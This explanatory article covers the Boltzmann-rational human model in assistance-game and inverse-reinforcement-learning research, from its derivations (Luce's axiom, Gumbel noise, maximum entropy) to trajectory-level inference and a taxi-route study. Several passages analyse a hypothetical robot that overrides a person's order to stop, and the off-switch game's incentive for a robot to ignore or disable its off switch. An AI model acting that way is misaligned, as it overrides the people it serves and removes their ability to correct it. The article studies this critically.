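# The Boltzmann-rational human in assistance-game research

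## What an assistance game needs to know about the human

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a machine that works for a person without knowing in advance what she wants. The machine has to infer her goals from her behaviour, which requires an assumption, called the human model, about how goals produce behaviour. The usual choice is the Boltzmann-rational human, though many papers prefer the term "noisily rational". This person mostly picks the option she considers best, sometimes picks a worse one, and makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones. The name refers to the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, whose formula for how particles spread over energy levels has the same exponential form as the model's formula for choice probabilities.

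The reason for building machines this way is that people are bad at writing down what they want. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which first defined assistance games formally, repeats a textbook example about a robot vacuum cleaner. If the designer rewards the robot for cleaning up dirt, its best strategy is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again, over and over. A robot that treats its objective as unknown and uses the householder's behaviour as evidence about it has some chance of avoiding this, but how much depends on what the robot assumes about the householder.

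### Reward, features, policies and Q-values

Suppose a woman comes home in muddy boots and walks from the front door to the kitchen. In the hall is a rug like the one *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) uses in its illustrations. She can walk straight across it, cut over one corner, or go around it.

Each route is a trajectory, meaning a sequence of states (where she stands, how dirty the rug is) and actions (her steps). A trajectory's features are properties that an observer can measure, such as the number of steps on the rug. A reward function scores trajectories by how much she wants them. Researchers often assume that the reward is a weighted sum of the features. Here the weights might be 8 for reaching the kitchen, −2 for each step on the rug and −1 for each step walked.

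| Route | Steps on rug | Total steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight across | 2 | 4 | 8 − 4 − 4 = 0 |
| Over the corner | 1 | 5 | 8 − 2 − 5 = 1 |
| Round the rug | 0 | 6 | 8 − 0 − 6 = 2 |

An onlooker can count the steps but cannot see the weights, which are the unknown parameters θ of the reward function.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, for example "with muddy boots, step aside at the door nine times out of ten". To choose a single step well, the human has to consider what can follow it. The Q-value of an action is the total reward she can expect if she takes that action now and acts well afterwards. At the front door, stepping straight ahead leaves two routes open, with total rewards of 0 and 1, so its Q-value is 1. Stepping aside commits her to the route round the rug and has a Q-value of 2.

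### Inferring reward from behaviour

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward function from behavior, which here means finding the weights from the woman's walks and a map of the hall. Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998, and *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave early methods for solving it.

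Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the problem into one of probability. The machine starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each candidate reward function before any observation. It also needs a likelihood, the probability of the observed behaviour if a given reward function were the true one. Bayes' rule combines them into a posterior:

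P(reward | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | reward) × P(reward)

The prior describes what people tend to want, and a designer can leave it vague. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior when the designer has no information. For problems with a goal, they suggest a prior under which most states have low reward and a few have high reward.

It is harder to stay neutral about the likelihood, because it is a claim about human psychology. Suppose the woman walks straight across the rug. If she always takes the route she likes best, the rug matters little to her. If she was reading her phone, the walk is almost no evidence of how much the rug matters to her. If she wrongly believed that her boots were clean, she may care about the rug a great deal. The walk is the same in all three cases, so a recording of it does not settle which psychology to apply. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement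 Learning* (2024) explicitly treats the link between reward and policy as a modelling assumption, with Boltzmann rationality as a common option and models of irrationality as alternatives.

Ramachandran and Amir state two assumptions about the demonstrator's psychology. The first is that she is trying to maximise her reward, rather than, for example, trying out routes to see what happens. The second is that her policy stays fixed, whatever she has done or seen before. The second assumption lets them treat each action as independent evidence and multiply the likelihoods together, but a person who learns, tires or changes her mind would violate it.

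### Why perfect choice is a bad assumption

The simplest human model assumes that the person always chooses the best option, and the early IRL papers used it. This model has two defects, both of which appear in the hall example.

Suppose the woman has the weights given above. She walks around the rug on ninety-nine days, but on the hundredth she is distracted and walks straight across. If the machine assumes she always chooses perfectly, her true weights give that last walk a probability of zero. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of those weights by this zero, and no later observation can raise it again. The only weights that make all one hundred walks optimal are those that make a step on the rug exactly as bad as one extra step of walking. All three routes then tie, so the machine infers that she does not mind which one she takes.

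The other defect remains even if she never makes a mistake. Perfect choice requires only that her route score at least as high as the alternatives. If she always goes round the rug, weights of −2 per step on the rug and −1 per step walked satisfy this, but so do −200 and −1. So does a reward function that is zero everywhere, since every route is then optimal. Ng and Russell call this degeneracy, and they use a heuristic that prefers reward functions that separate the observed policy from the alternatives as widely as possible. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that no single experiment can show that a person's reward is not constant. More data of the same kind would not help either. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), crediting Russell, note that even perfect information about optimal behaviour leaves the reward undetermined.

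This matters once the machine has to act somewhere new. Reward functions that agree about the old setting may have different optimal policies in the next one, and *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement* (2025) starts from this difficulty. Suppose the way round the rug in a second hall takes twenty extra steps, which add −20 to the reward. If the weight on the rug is −2, two steps across it add only −4, so a robot fetching something for the woman should cross. If the weight is −200, crossing adds −400, so the robot should take the detour.

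### The Boltzmann rule

The Boltzmann-rational model replaces "she picks the best option" with a graded rule. The probability that she picks option c from a set of options is

P(c | r) = exp(β × r(c)) / Σ exp(β × r(c′))

where r(c) is the reward of the option and the sum in the denominator, the normalising constant, runs over everything she could have chosen. The rationality parameter β sets how strongly her choices follow reward. For the three routes, worth 0, 1 and 2, the rule gives these probabilities:

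| Route | Reward | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight across | 0 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.002 |
| Over the corner | 1 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Round the rug | 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.95 |

At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows without limit she becomes the perfect chooser. For any fixed β in between, the odds that she picks one option over another depend only on the gap in reward between them. With a gap of one unit, she is about 2.7 times as likely to choose the better option as the worse at β = 1, and about 20 times as likely at β = 3.

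Under this likelihood, the hundredth walk does limited damage. If the woman were indifferent, each route would have a probability of one third. At β = 1, every walk round the rug therefore favours her true weights over indifference by two to one, while the slip favours indifference by 3.7 to one. Two ordinary walks more than make up for the slip. The same arithmetic applies to the constant reward, which makes the same predictions as indifference and so becomes less probable relative to the true weights with every detour she takes.

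The machine recovers more slowly if it assumes a higher β. At β = 3, the slip is evidence of about 140 to one against the true weights, and the machine needs five ordinary walks to offset it. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2023) proves more generally that after a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. The likelihood reaches zero in the limit, where the human is assumed to choose perfectly.

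Her choices still leave some ambiguity about her rewards. Adding the same amount to every option's reward doesn't change the choice probabilities, because the addition cancels between numerator and denominator. All three routes end in the kitchen, so the machine can't learn from these walks how much she wants to get there. Doubling every reward also has the same effect as doubling β, so without independent information about β, the machine can't tell whether she cares a lot but chooses carelessly or cares less but chooses carefully.

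For behaviour that unfolds step by step, Ramachandran and Amir apply the rule to single actions and replace the reward with the Q-value. At the front door, with Q-values of 2 and 1 and β = 1, the woman steps aside with probability 0.73. The rule over whole routes gave 0.67 for the same detour, so the two versions are similar but not equivalent. They tested the approach on randomly generated problems of 10 to 1,000 states, using deliberately imperfect simulated demonstrators. One had stopped learning before it reached the best policy, and the other looked only a limited number of steps ahead. In both cases their method recovered rewards closer to the truth than Ng and Russell's algorithm did. This is decent evidence that a likelihood that allows for errors works better than one that doesn't when the demonstrator errs, but weaker evidence for the exponential form in particular, since neither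 demonstrator chose by the Boltzmann rule.

They justified the exponential only by saying that it fitted their assumptions and was "easy to reason with". There are better justifications, including an axiom about choice from the psychologist R. Duncan Luce. Jeon and colleagues note that the rule is widely used in psychology, economics and AI. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still adopts it as "the standard Boltzmann rationality model".

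Notation for the rationality parameter varies between papers. Ramachandran and Amir write α, and the 2016 paper on cooperative IRL writes λ. Jeon and colleagues and Ghosal and colleagues write β, with 0 for random choice and infinity for perfect choice. But *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses β for the inverse, so 0 means a perfectly rational human and infinity a random one. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) does the same, though it calls β "the rationality parameter". From here on, β always measures rationality, and its inverse, the temperature, is τ = 1/β. Formulas from the off-switch and obedience papers appear with τ in place of their β.

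### Why deference depends on the human model

In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) alone, the machine only observes the human. If it watched a woman make coffee every morning and adopted her reward function as its own, it would end up wanting coffee. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this example to show why a machine shouldn't simply copy a person's goals. In an assistance game, the human and the machine both act in the same world and both receive the human's reward, but only she knows what that reward is. The machine starts with a prior over the possibilities. It does well only if she does well by her own standards, so it has a reason to learn what she wants, and she has a reason to teach it. It learns from her actions, including her orders and objections.

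The weight an objection deserves then depends on β. Suppose the household robot proposes to put the muddy rug in the washing machine. It assigns a 90% probability to her wanting this (worth +1 to her) and a 10% probability to the wash ruining a rug she loves (worth −1). Leaving the rug alone is worth 0. She tells the robot to stop.

If the robot assumes that she always chooses correctly, her objection proves that the wash would be a mistake. If it models her as Boltzmann-rational with β = 3, the probability of a mistake rises from 10% to 69%, and the robot should leave the rug alone. With β = 1, the probability rises only to 23%, so the robot calculates that she has probably misjudged her own interests and that washing the rug would serve her better. The robot switches from complying to overriding when β falls below about 2.2, even though its goal of serving her, its prior and her instruction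 stay the same.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analyse this trade-off for a robot that can disable its own off switch. They attribute its incentive to defer to its uncertainty about what the person wants and its assumption that she is effective at choosing what she wants. A low estimate of the person's effectiveness is sometimes right. In their example, a self-driving car is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and it would be irresponsible to show the passenger a big red off switch. But a car that badly underestimates β for a competent adult has the same reason to ignore her.

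## Three derivations of the exponential choice rule

Whether the household robot obeys or overrides a person depends on how often the Boltzmann rule predicts she will make mistakes. The three main arguments for the rule start from an axiom about consistent choice, random noise in how people value their options, and a principle for assigning probabilities with limited knowledge. All three lead to the same formula, but they rest on different assumptions about people, and how a machine should treat a surprising choice depends on which assumptions hold.

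### Luce's choice axiom

R. Duncan Luce published his axiom in *Individual Choice Behavior* (1959). It links choices from a large set to choices from a smaller set inside it. Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues (2021), in *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality*, state it as follows, for any option a in a subset B of A:

P(a from A) = P(a from B) × P(B from A)

Here P(B from A) is the probability that a choice from A falls in B. In the hall, let B be the two routes that touch the rug. The probability that the woman cuts the corner must equal the probability that she steps on the rug times the probability that she would cut the corner if those two routes were the only ones.

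The choice formula follows in one step. Luce also assumes that every option has some chance of being picked. Write v(a) for the probability of picking a from the full set A. Dividing both sides of the axiom by P(B from A) gives

P(a from B) = v(a) / Σ v(b)

where the sum runs over the options in B. One positive number per option therefore predicts the choices from every subset. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, adds that these numbers are unique up to multiplication by a constant.

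The odds of choosing option a over option b are v(a)/v(b), whatever other options are available. This property is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). At β = 1, the woman is 2.7 times as likely to go round the rug as to cut the corner, and that ratio stays the same if someone blocks the way straight across.

IIA rules out some ordinary kinds of carelessness. Suppose she takes the best route nine days in ten, and on the tenth picks at random because she is distracted. With three routes, the odds of going round rather than over the corner are 28 to one. If the straight route is blocked, they fall to 19 to one, but IIA requires them to stay the same. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) gives the same rule, which reinforcement-learning researchers call ε-greedy, as an example of a violation.

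Luce's axiom does not specify how v depends on reward. If v were the reward plus one, the three routes would have probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, and the axiom would still hold. To derive the exponential rule, *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) explicitly adds the assumption that an option's desirability is an exponential function of its reward.

Pitis gives a condition that would justify this step, which is that the odds between two options depend only on the difference in their rewards. Call this function ψ. The odds of going round rather than over the corner, times the odds of the corner rather than straight across, must equal the odds of going round rather than straight across. So

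ψ(d₁) × ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂)

for any two reward gaps d₁ and d₂. If better options are always more probable, the only solutions are ψ(d) = exp(βd) with β > 0. Pitis notes that Luce used the same argument in his book. The condition is a real claim about psychology, since it means that a gap between 0 and 1 affects choice exactly as much as a gap between 100 and 101. Someone who notices small differences between cheap things but overlooks them between expensive ones would violate it, unless her reward function already reflected this.

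Luce wrote in 1977 that the axiom's greatest strength was perhaps its use as "a canon of probabilistic rationality". Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove a version of this. If some options may have zero probability, a person satisfies the axiom exactly when she first narrows the set to the options that are best by some consistent preference, and then chooses among those using Luce's formula. But a Boltzmann-rational human with finite β chooses every option with positive probability, so the first stage eliminates nothing. On this account she ranks all three routes as equally good, and v only describes how she breaks the tie. The theorem shows that her choices from different sets are consistent with one another, but it gives no reason to think that crossing the rug now and then is sensible.

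According to a tribute on the website Decision Science News, Luce offered the axiom as a simple theory with surprising consequences and did not claim it was the correct one. When people violated it, the violation would often show which part of the theory needed more work.

But finding violations requires varied data. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024), in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*, point out that the classical results need choices from every possible set or from every pair, and actual datasets usually contain neither. A robot that watches a woman choose among the same three routes every day can't test the axiom, because any three positive frequencies fit some v.

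### Random utility and Gumbel noise

Luce's axiom doesn't explain why choices vary, but the psychologist L. L. Thurstone had proposed an explanation in 1927. In his model, the strength of each option's impression on a person is a fixed value plus random noise, and she picks the option with the strongest impression at that moment. Thurstone assumed normally distributed noise but said other distributions might do better.

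One that leads exactly to Luce's formula is the Gumbel distribution, which Yellott calls the double exponential. Statisticians know it as a limiting distribution for the largest of many independent draws. Suppose option i has the noisy value r(i) + ε(i), where the noise terms are independent and

P(ε ≤ x) = exp(−exp(−βx))

Yellott gives a short proof, crediting the result to Holman and Marley:

1. Multiply every noisy value by β, which does not change which one is largest. The noise term βε(i) then has the same distribution as −log Y(i), where Y(i) is an exponential random variable, the kind that describes the waiting time until a radioactive atom decays.
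2. Write v(i) = exp(β × r(i)). The scaled value of option i becomes log(v(i)/Y(i)), so the largest value belongs to the option with the smallest Y(i)/v(i).
3. Y(i)/v(i) is itself an exponential waiting time, with rate v(i). The choice is a race in which the first alarm to ring wins, and better options have faster alarms.
4. The probability that alarm i rings at time y, with all the others still silent, is v(i) × exp(−y Σ v(j)), where the sum includes i. Integrating over y from zero to infinity gives v(i)/Σ v(j), which is the Boltzmann rule.

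The parameter β is now the inverse of the noise scale. The standard deviation of the noise is about 1.28/β, which is larger than the one-unit gap between neighbouring routes at β = 1 and less than half that gap at β = 3.

The Gumbel shape is hard to justify psychologically. Yellott shows that for choices between two options, other noise distributions give exactly the same predictions as the Gumbel. When the experiment includes sets of three, only the Gumbel gives the exponential choice rule. He also derives the Gumbel from a more intuitive condition. Suppose someone is offered a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk, and then k identical servings of each. If the probability that she picks coffee is the same for every k, and her choices come from independent noise of Thurstone's kind, the noise must be Gumbel.

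Normal noise gives nearly the same results as Gumbel noise in ordinary pairwise choices. With a one-unit gap and β = 1, the better option is chosen with probability 0.73 under Gumbel noise and 0.71 under normal noise of the same variance. The difference matters more for rare mistakes. With a two-unit gap and β = 3, the worse option is chosen about 25 times in 10,000 under Gumbel noise and about 5 times under normal noise. A robot that assumed normal noise would therefore treat such a mistake as roughly five times stronger evidence against the woman's true weights.

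Economists call this formula the multinomial or conditional logit. Daniel McFadden's *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* is dated 1972 and was published in 1974. Yellott credits the published version with an independent proof that, under an extra assumption, only Gumbel noise is fully equivalent to Luce's axiom.

In economics, choices that look random need not be mistakes. McFadden's *Modeling the Choice of Residential Location* begins with the "classical, economically rational consumer", who weighs the attributes of every available home and chooses the best one. In this account, choices look random because the researcher can't observe everything the consumer cares about.

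The two readings imply opposite actions for the robot. In the washing-machine example, the robot assumed β = 1, decided that the woman's objection was probably a mistake, and washed the rug anyway. But if the noise is part of what she wants, perhaps because her grandmother made the rug and the robot has no feature for that, then her objection is correct by her own standards and the robot should stop whatever the value of β. Watching more choices of the same kind wouldn't help the robot decide between the readings, because the choice probabilities are identical under both.

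### Maximum entropy

Another derivation starts from what the modeller knows, without modelling the person's thought process. The entropy of a set of choice probabilities, −Σ p log p, is zero when one option is certain and largest when all are equally likely. Under the principle of maximum entropy, the modeller picks the distribution with the highest entropy among those that fit the known facts, on the grounds that any other would add information the modeller doesn't have.

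Suppose the only known fact is the average reward R that the woman obtains. To maximise entropy subject to this, and to the probabilities adding up to one, attach a Lagrange multiplier to each constraint:

L = −Σ p(i) log p(i) + β(Σ p(i) r(i) − R) + μ(Σ p(i) − 1)

Setting the derivative with respect to p(i) to zero gives

−log p(i) − 1 + β r(i) + μ = 0

and so p(i) = exp(μ − 1) × exp(β × r(i)). The first factor is the same for every option, so it must be one divided by the normalising constant. Entropy is strictly concave, which makes this the only maximum. The rationality parameter is the multiplier on the reward constraint, and the modeller solves for the value that produces the average R. Maximum-entropy IRL applies the same step to whole trajectories.

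Jeon and colleagues use this argument in the appendix to their paper on reward-rational choice. They connect it to Herbert Simon's idea that people satisfice, or settle for an option that is good enough. They represent a satisficing human as someone whose average reward falls short of the best available by ε, and each ε corresponds to one β. In the hall, a shortfall of 0 means perfect choice, a shortfall of 1 means random choice (β = 0), and a larger shortfall means she tends to pick bad routes, which makes β negative.

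They conclude that satisficing and Boltzmann rationality are equivalent, which is too strong. Here are three ways in which the woman could average a reward of 1.5:

| Behaviour | Straight across | Over the corner | Round the rug | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts any route worth at least 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| Goes round, but forgets one day in four | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Boltzmann-rational, β ≈ 0.83 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.62 | 0.90 |

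The woman in the top row is the satisficer, in Simon's sense, and she never walks straight across. The Boltzmann distribution matches her average but not her choices, so it is a reasonable guess only if the modeller knows her average and not how she decides.

Holding ε fixed also conflicts with Luce's axiom. If someone blocks the way straight across, the remaining routes are worth 1 and 2, and an average shortfall of 0.5 now means picking between them at random. The matching β drops from 0.83 to 0, and the odds of going round rather than over the corner drop from 2.3:1 to 1:1. The two arguments therefore give the same formula for a single set of options but can imply different choices when the set changes.

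### β as the price of deliberation

The maximum-entropy calculation has a close relative that does describe a decision process. Suppose the woman has a habit, a set of probabilities q(i) with which she would take each route if she didn't think about it. Moving away from the habit takes thought, and thought has a cost. She chooses her probabilities p to maximise

Σ p(i) r(i) − τ Σ p(i) log(p(i)/q(i))

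The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far p has moved from q in units of information. The temperature τ = 1/β is the amount subtracted from her expected reward for each unit. The same Lagrange step gives p(i) ∝ q(i) × exp(β × r(i)), so when thinking takes little effort, β is high and she chooses well. Pitis attributes this reading to Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun, whose 2013 paper used thermodynamics to model decisions in which processing information uses up resources. Jeon and colleagues say that Ortega and Braun's framework gives the Boltzmann rule much the same meaning as the argument Jeon and colleagues make, but is more elaborate than they needed.

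The plain Boltzmann rule is the special case in which the habit treats all options equally. Suppose instead that, when she isn't thinking, she walks straight across 80% of the time and takes each of the other routes 10% of the time. With β = 1, she walks straight across on 44% of days, compared with 9% under the plain rule. A robot that didn't know about the habit would conclude that she hardly minds a dirty rug. With β = 3, she walks straight across on only 2% of days, because she thinks enough to overcome the habit.

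Economists have a similar theory called rational inattention, in which a person doesn't know what the options are worth and gives up some utility to learn about them. As Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues explain, Matějka and McKay derived the logit formula from this theory in 2015. The person's prior beliefs take the place of the habit, and the noise parameter is the utility she gives up for each unit of information. As that amount falls to zero, she stops making errors.

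Both versions make random-looking choice a rational response to limits, but they produce the exponential rule only if the cost of thinking has this particular form. Pitis discusses a family of alternatives in which the worst options can get zero probability, which would bring back the problem of a single slip ruling out the woman's true weights. He also cites a 2015 theorem by Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki, which shows that entropy is the only cost in a broad class whose choice rule satisfies IIA. An advocate of the cost-of-thinking argument therefore has to defend either this exact cost or Luce's axiom.

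### An axiomatic result from 2026

In a July 2026 paper, Silviu Pitis tries to explain how random choice can be rational. In standard decision theory, the independence axiom of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern makes the value of a lottery equal to the average of its prizes' values, weighted by their probabilities. A person who chooses randomly among routes worth 0, 1 and 2 therefore faces a lottery worth at most 2, and usually less, so she would do better to take the best route every time.

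Pitis's answer is to separate chance from choice. He applies the independence axiom only to randomness in the environment, such as whether the floor turns out to be wet. For the agent's own choices, he uses different axioms:

- **Policy IIA:** the odds between two actions depend only on the difference between their Q-values.
- **Value IIA:** the probability of an action depends only on how much value the set of options would lose without it.
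- **Monotonicity:** better actions are more probable, and improving an action never makes the set less valuable.

He also assumes that preferences stay consistent over time and that the agent has at least three actions. He proves that an agent satisfies these axioms if and only if, for some β > 0, it chooses by the Boltzmann rule, its policy maximises expected Q-value plus τ times the policy's entropy, and it values a situation at τ × log Σ exp(β × Q). This value also determines the Q-values of earlier actions through the soft Bellman equation used in reinforcement learning.

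In the hall at β = 1, the average reward of the woman's choices is 1.58 and their entropy is 0.83, so under the theorem her position at the door is worth 2.41, more than the best route. Pitis interprets the difference between 1.58 and 2.41 as the value of being able to choose for oneself. If someone blocks the way straight across, the value of her position falls by 0.094. Under the theorem, the probability of an action is 1 − exp(−β × loss), where the loss is the fall in value when that action is blocked. This gives a probability of 0.09 for going straight across, the same as in the Boltzmann table.

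The value formula also explains an earlier discrepancy. Applying the Boltzmann rule to ordinary Q-values at the front door gave a 0.73 probability of stepping aside, while applying it to whole routes gave 0.67. The ordinary Q-value of stepping straight ahead is the value of the better of the two routes it leaves open. Replacing it with the theorem's value for the two routes together, log(1 + e) ≈ 1.31, makes the first calculation give 0.67 as well.

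Pitis calls Value IIA, which is a new assumption, a strong one and says that much of the theorem depends on it. He assumes that choosing has value and doesn't try to explain why. He also proves that the reward an agent actually collects never falls as β rises, so random choice does not increase its reward in a fully known environment. Readers who don't think a set of options can be worth more than its best member have little reason to accept the second half of the theorem.

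An assistance game depends more on the first half, and whether it holds for a given person is an empirical question. Pitis suggests testing this by fixing two actions, adding or removing others, and seeing whether the odds between the two change. The theorem doesn't determine β either, and he notes that no set of axioms does. The theorem requires at least three actions because, with only two, many other increasing functions of the difference in value satisfy Policy IIA, so the axioms don't force the exponential. Pitis makes this point about people comparing pairs of AI outputs, but it also applies to a person who can only let a robot continue or switch it off, unless she follows the same rule when choosing among more actions.

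### Description, rational response or default

Someone who uses the Boltzmann rule might mean that people really choose this way, that choosing this way is rational for a limited agent, or that it is a neutral assumption for a modeller who knows little. Researchers often move between these claims without saying so, but the evidence for each is different.

Luce's axiom and random utility support the descriptive claim, because they predict how choices change when the options change. The evidence for these predictions is mixed. Yellott reports that a large set of pairwise choices fitted Luce's model well, but fitted two rival models about equally well. Gérard Debreu objected in 1960 that near-duplicate options break the axiom. Wise and Hausman (1978), in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, found the logit attractive because it was easy to compute, but called IIA "quite unrealistic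 in many choice situations" and proposed a model in which the noise on different options can be correlated. Steverson, Brandenburger and Glimcher (2017) cite a 2013 choice experiment that confirmed several predictions of a rival model, based on normalisation, that permits violations of IIA. The rule is probably a decent approximation when the options are few and clearly distinct.

The cost-of-thinking argument supports the claim that the rule is a rational response to limits, provided that thinking takes as much effort as the formula assumes. Pitis uses the axioms of his theorem to prescribe what an agent should do, whereas Luce, he points out, was trying to model human choice. A designer who accepts the axioms has a reason to build a robot that chooses by the Boltzmann rule, but they give no evidence that the robot's owner chooses that way.

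Maximum entropy justifies the exponential rule only as a neutral default. This default makes no prediction about how people decide, so experiments on people can't refute it. The modeller should replace it after learning something specific, such as that the woman usually forgets her boots are muddy. Its neutrality also depends on how the modeller lists the options. At β = 0 every listed option gets equal probability, so listing one of the three routes twice raises its share from a third to a half. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, warned that researchers can use, or misuse, the logit without any theory of choice.

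Several independent arguments lead to the Boltzmann form, which Pitis takes as a sign of its importance. That is fair as a point about mathematics, but it adds little to the case that a particular person follows the rule, since each argument helps only if its assumptions are true of her. The robot that washes the rug against her wishes relies on the claim that she does follow it. At β = 1, the robot expects her to object to 27% of the washes that would be good for her, and only evidence about her could justify that number.

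## From single choices to whole courses of action

The Boltzmann rule gives probabilities for a single choice from a set of options. Someone who walks through a hall or drives across a city makes many choices in a row, and each affects what she can do next. To model this, a researcher must decide whether to apply the exponential to each action separately or to the whole trajectory. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the phrase "noisily expert" for both versions, but the two can predict opposite choices when outcomes are uncertain.

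### One action at a time

In Bayesian IRL, Ramachandran and Amir apply the rule to single actions. The person picks each action with probability proportional to exp(β × Q), where Q is the action's value if she acts perfectly afterwards. In the hall at β = 1, the woman steps aside at the door with probability 0.73, as before. If she steps straight ahead instead, she then cuts the corner with probability 0.73 and walks straight across with probability 0.27. Overall, she therefore steps aside at the door with probability 0.73, cuts the corner with probability 0.20 and walks straight across with probability 0.07.

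This person makes mistakes but plans as if she will never make another. She values stepping straight ahead at 1, the reward for then cutting the corner. But after that step she goes straight across instead 27% of the time, so her average reward is only 0.73.

The rule's denominator depends on the reward function being tested, so it shouldn't cancel when two reward functions are compared. Ramachandran and Amir fold it into a single constant, which does cancel when their algorithm makes that comparison. Without the denominator, adding 1 to the value of reaching the kitchen makes every recorded step 2.7 times as likely at β = 1, although it doesn't change which route she prefers.

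The method also takes a lot of computation, since each candidate reward function has its own optimal policy. Ramachandran and Amir reduce the computation by moving through the space of reward functions in small steps and recomputing the policy only when a step changes which actions are best. They also prove that Ng and Russell's earlier algorithm is a special case of their method. If the demonstrator's policy is optimal and fully known, that algorithm returns the most probable reward function under a prior that assigns higher probability to rewards near zero.

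### Weighting whole trajectories

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, started from the problem of imitating a person. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, as in the hall, a machine whose behaviour has the same average feature values as the woman's also earns the same average reward, whatever her weights are. Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng had used this fact in 2004 to build machines that imitate an expert without identifying her reward function.

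Write f(ζ) for the feature counts of trajectory ζ, and f̃ for the average counts in the demonstrations. The feature-matching constraint is

Σ P(ζ) f(ζ) = f̃

Many distributions over trajectories satisfy it. Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy. The derivation is the same as for a single choice, except that each feature gets its own Lagrange multiplier. When the person's actions have certain outcomes, the result is

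P(ζ | θ) = exp(θ · f(ζ)) / Z(θ)

The multipliers θ are the reward weights. There is no separate β because the size of θ already determines how strongly behaviour follows reward.

To find θ, the machine maximises the likelihood of the demonstrations. The average log-likelihood is θ · f̃ − log Z(θ), and the derivative of log Z(θ) is the average feature count that the model predicts. The gradient is therefore

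f̃ − Σ P(ζ | θ) f(ζ)

or observed minus expected feature counts. In the hall, each step on the rug saves one step of walking, so the walks reveal only the difference between the two weights, which is −1 for the woman's true weights. Suppose she averages 0.42 steps on the rug per walk. The machine starts with a difference of 0, which makes all three routes equally likely and predicts an average of 1 step. The gradient is −0.58, so the machine lowers the difference. At −0.58 the model predicts 0.63 steps and the gradient is −0.21. At −1 it predicts 0.42 steps, the gradient is zero and the search stops.

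The inferred weight depends only on the averages. If the woman went round the rug on 79 days in 100 and straight across on the other 21, she would again average 0.42 steps on the rug, and the machine would infer the same weight even though she never cut the corner. If she never touched the rug, no finite weight would match her average. Ziebart and colleagues limit such estimates by penalizing large weights.

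### The normalising constant

Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ · f(ζ)) over every trajectory the person could have taken. It makes the inference depend on her alternatives, which matter because we can infer little about her preferences from a walk across the rug if she had no way around it.

The number of trajectories grows exponentially with their length, so listing them all is usually impossible. Ziebart and colleagues instead work backwards from the end. For each action available in a state, they multiply the exponentiated reward for that step by the total weight of the state it leads to, then add these products to get the total weight of the current state. In the hall, stepping straight ahead has a total weight of 1 + e ≈ 3.7 and stepping aside has a weight of e² ≈ 7.4, so the probability of stepping aside is 0.67, the same as under the rule over whole routes. A second pass, forwards from the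 start, gives the expected number of visits to each state and hence the expected feature counts.

The sum can be infinite if trajectories can be any length, even when every step has a negative reward. Suppose a driver can go round either of two loops as often as she likes, with a reward of −0.5 each time. Each extra circuit doubles the number of trajectories but multiplies the weight of each by 0.61, so the total grows without limit.

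### Roads that fork, and a test on taxi drivers

Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the difference from Bayesian IRL with three equally good routes between two places. Two of the routes share their first stretch of road and then split. If the driver chooses one action at a time, she takes the other route half the time and each of these two a quarter of the time. If the rule applies to whole trajectories, she takes each route a third of the time.

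They regard the uneven split as a defect, because the best route may not be the most probable one. Suppose one of the two routes that share a road is better than the other two routes by 0.1. At β = 1, the action version gives the separate route a probability of 48% and the best route only 28%. But weighting trajectories has a corresponding weakness. If the two routes that share a road differ only in which side of a traffic island the driver passes, it is hard to see why that road should get two thirds of the traffic.

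Ziebart and colleagues compared the versions on GPS records they collected from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles. Their road map had over 300,000 segments, and they described each route using 22 features based on its road types, speeds, lanes and turns. They fitted the models to a fifth of the usable trips and tested them on the other 7,403, giving each model the start and destination.

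| Model | Average share of route predicted | Trips at least 90% right |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum-margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Action version, most likely route | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Action version, lowest-cost route | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Maximum-margin planning looks for weights that make the observed routes clearly better than the alternatives. The maximum-entropy model did best, but it beat the action version by only one or two percentage points. It also gave the drivers' actual routes about 2.9 times the probability that the action version did, on average. Part of that difference in probability may arise because Ziebart and colleagues fitted the maximum-entropy model using only a fixed class of reasonably good routes, and leaving out bad routes raises the probability of the rest.

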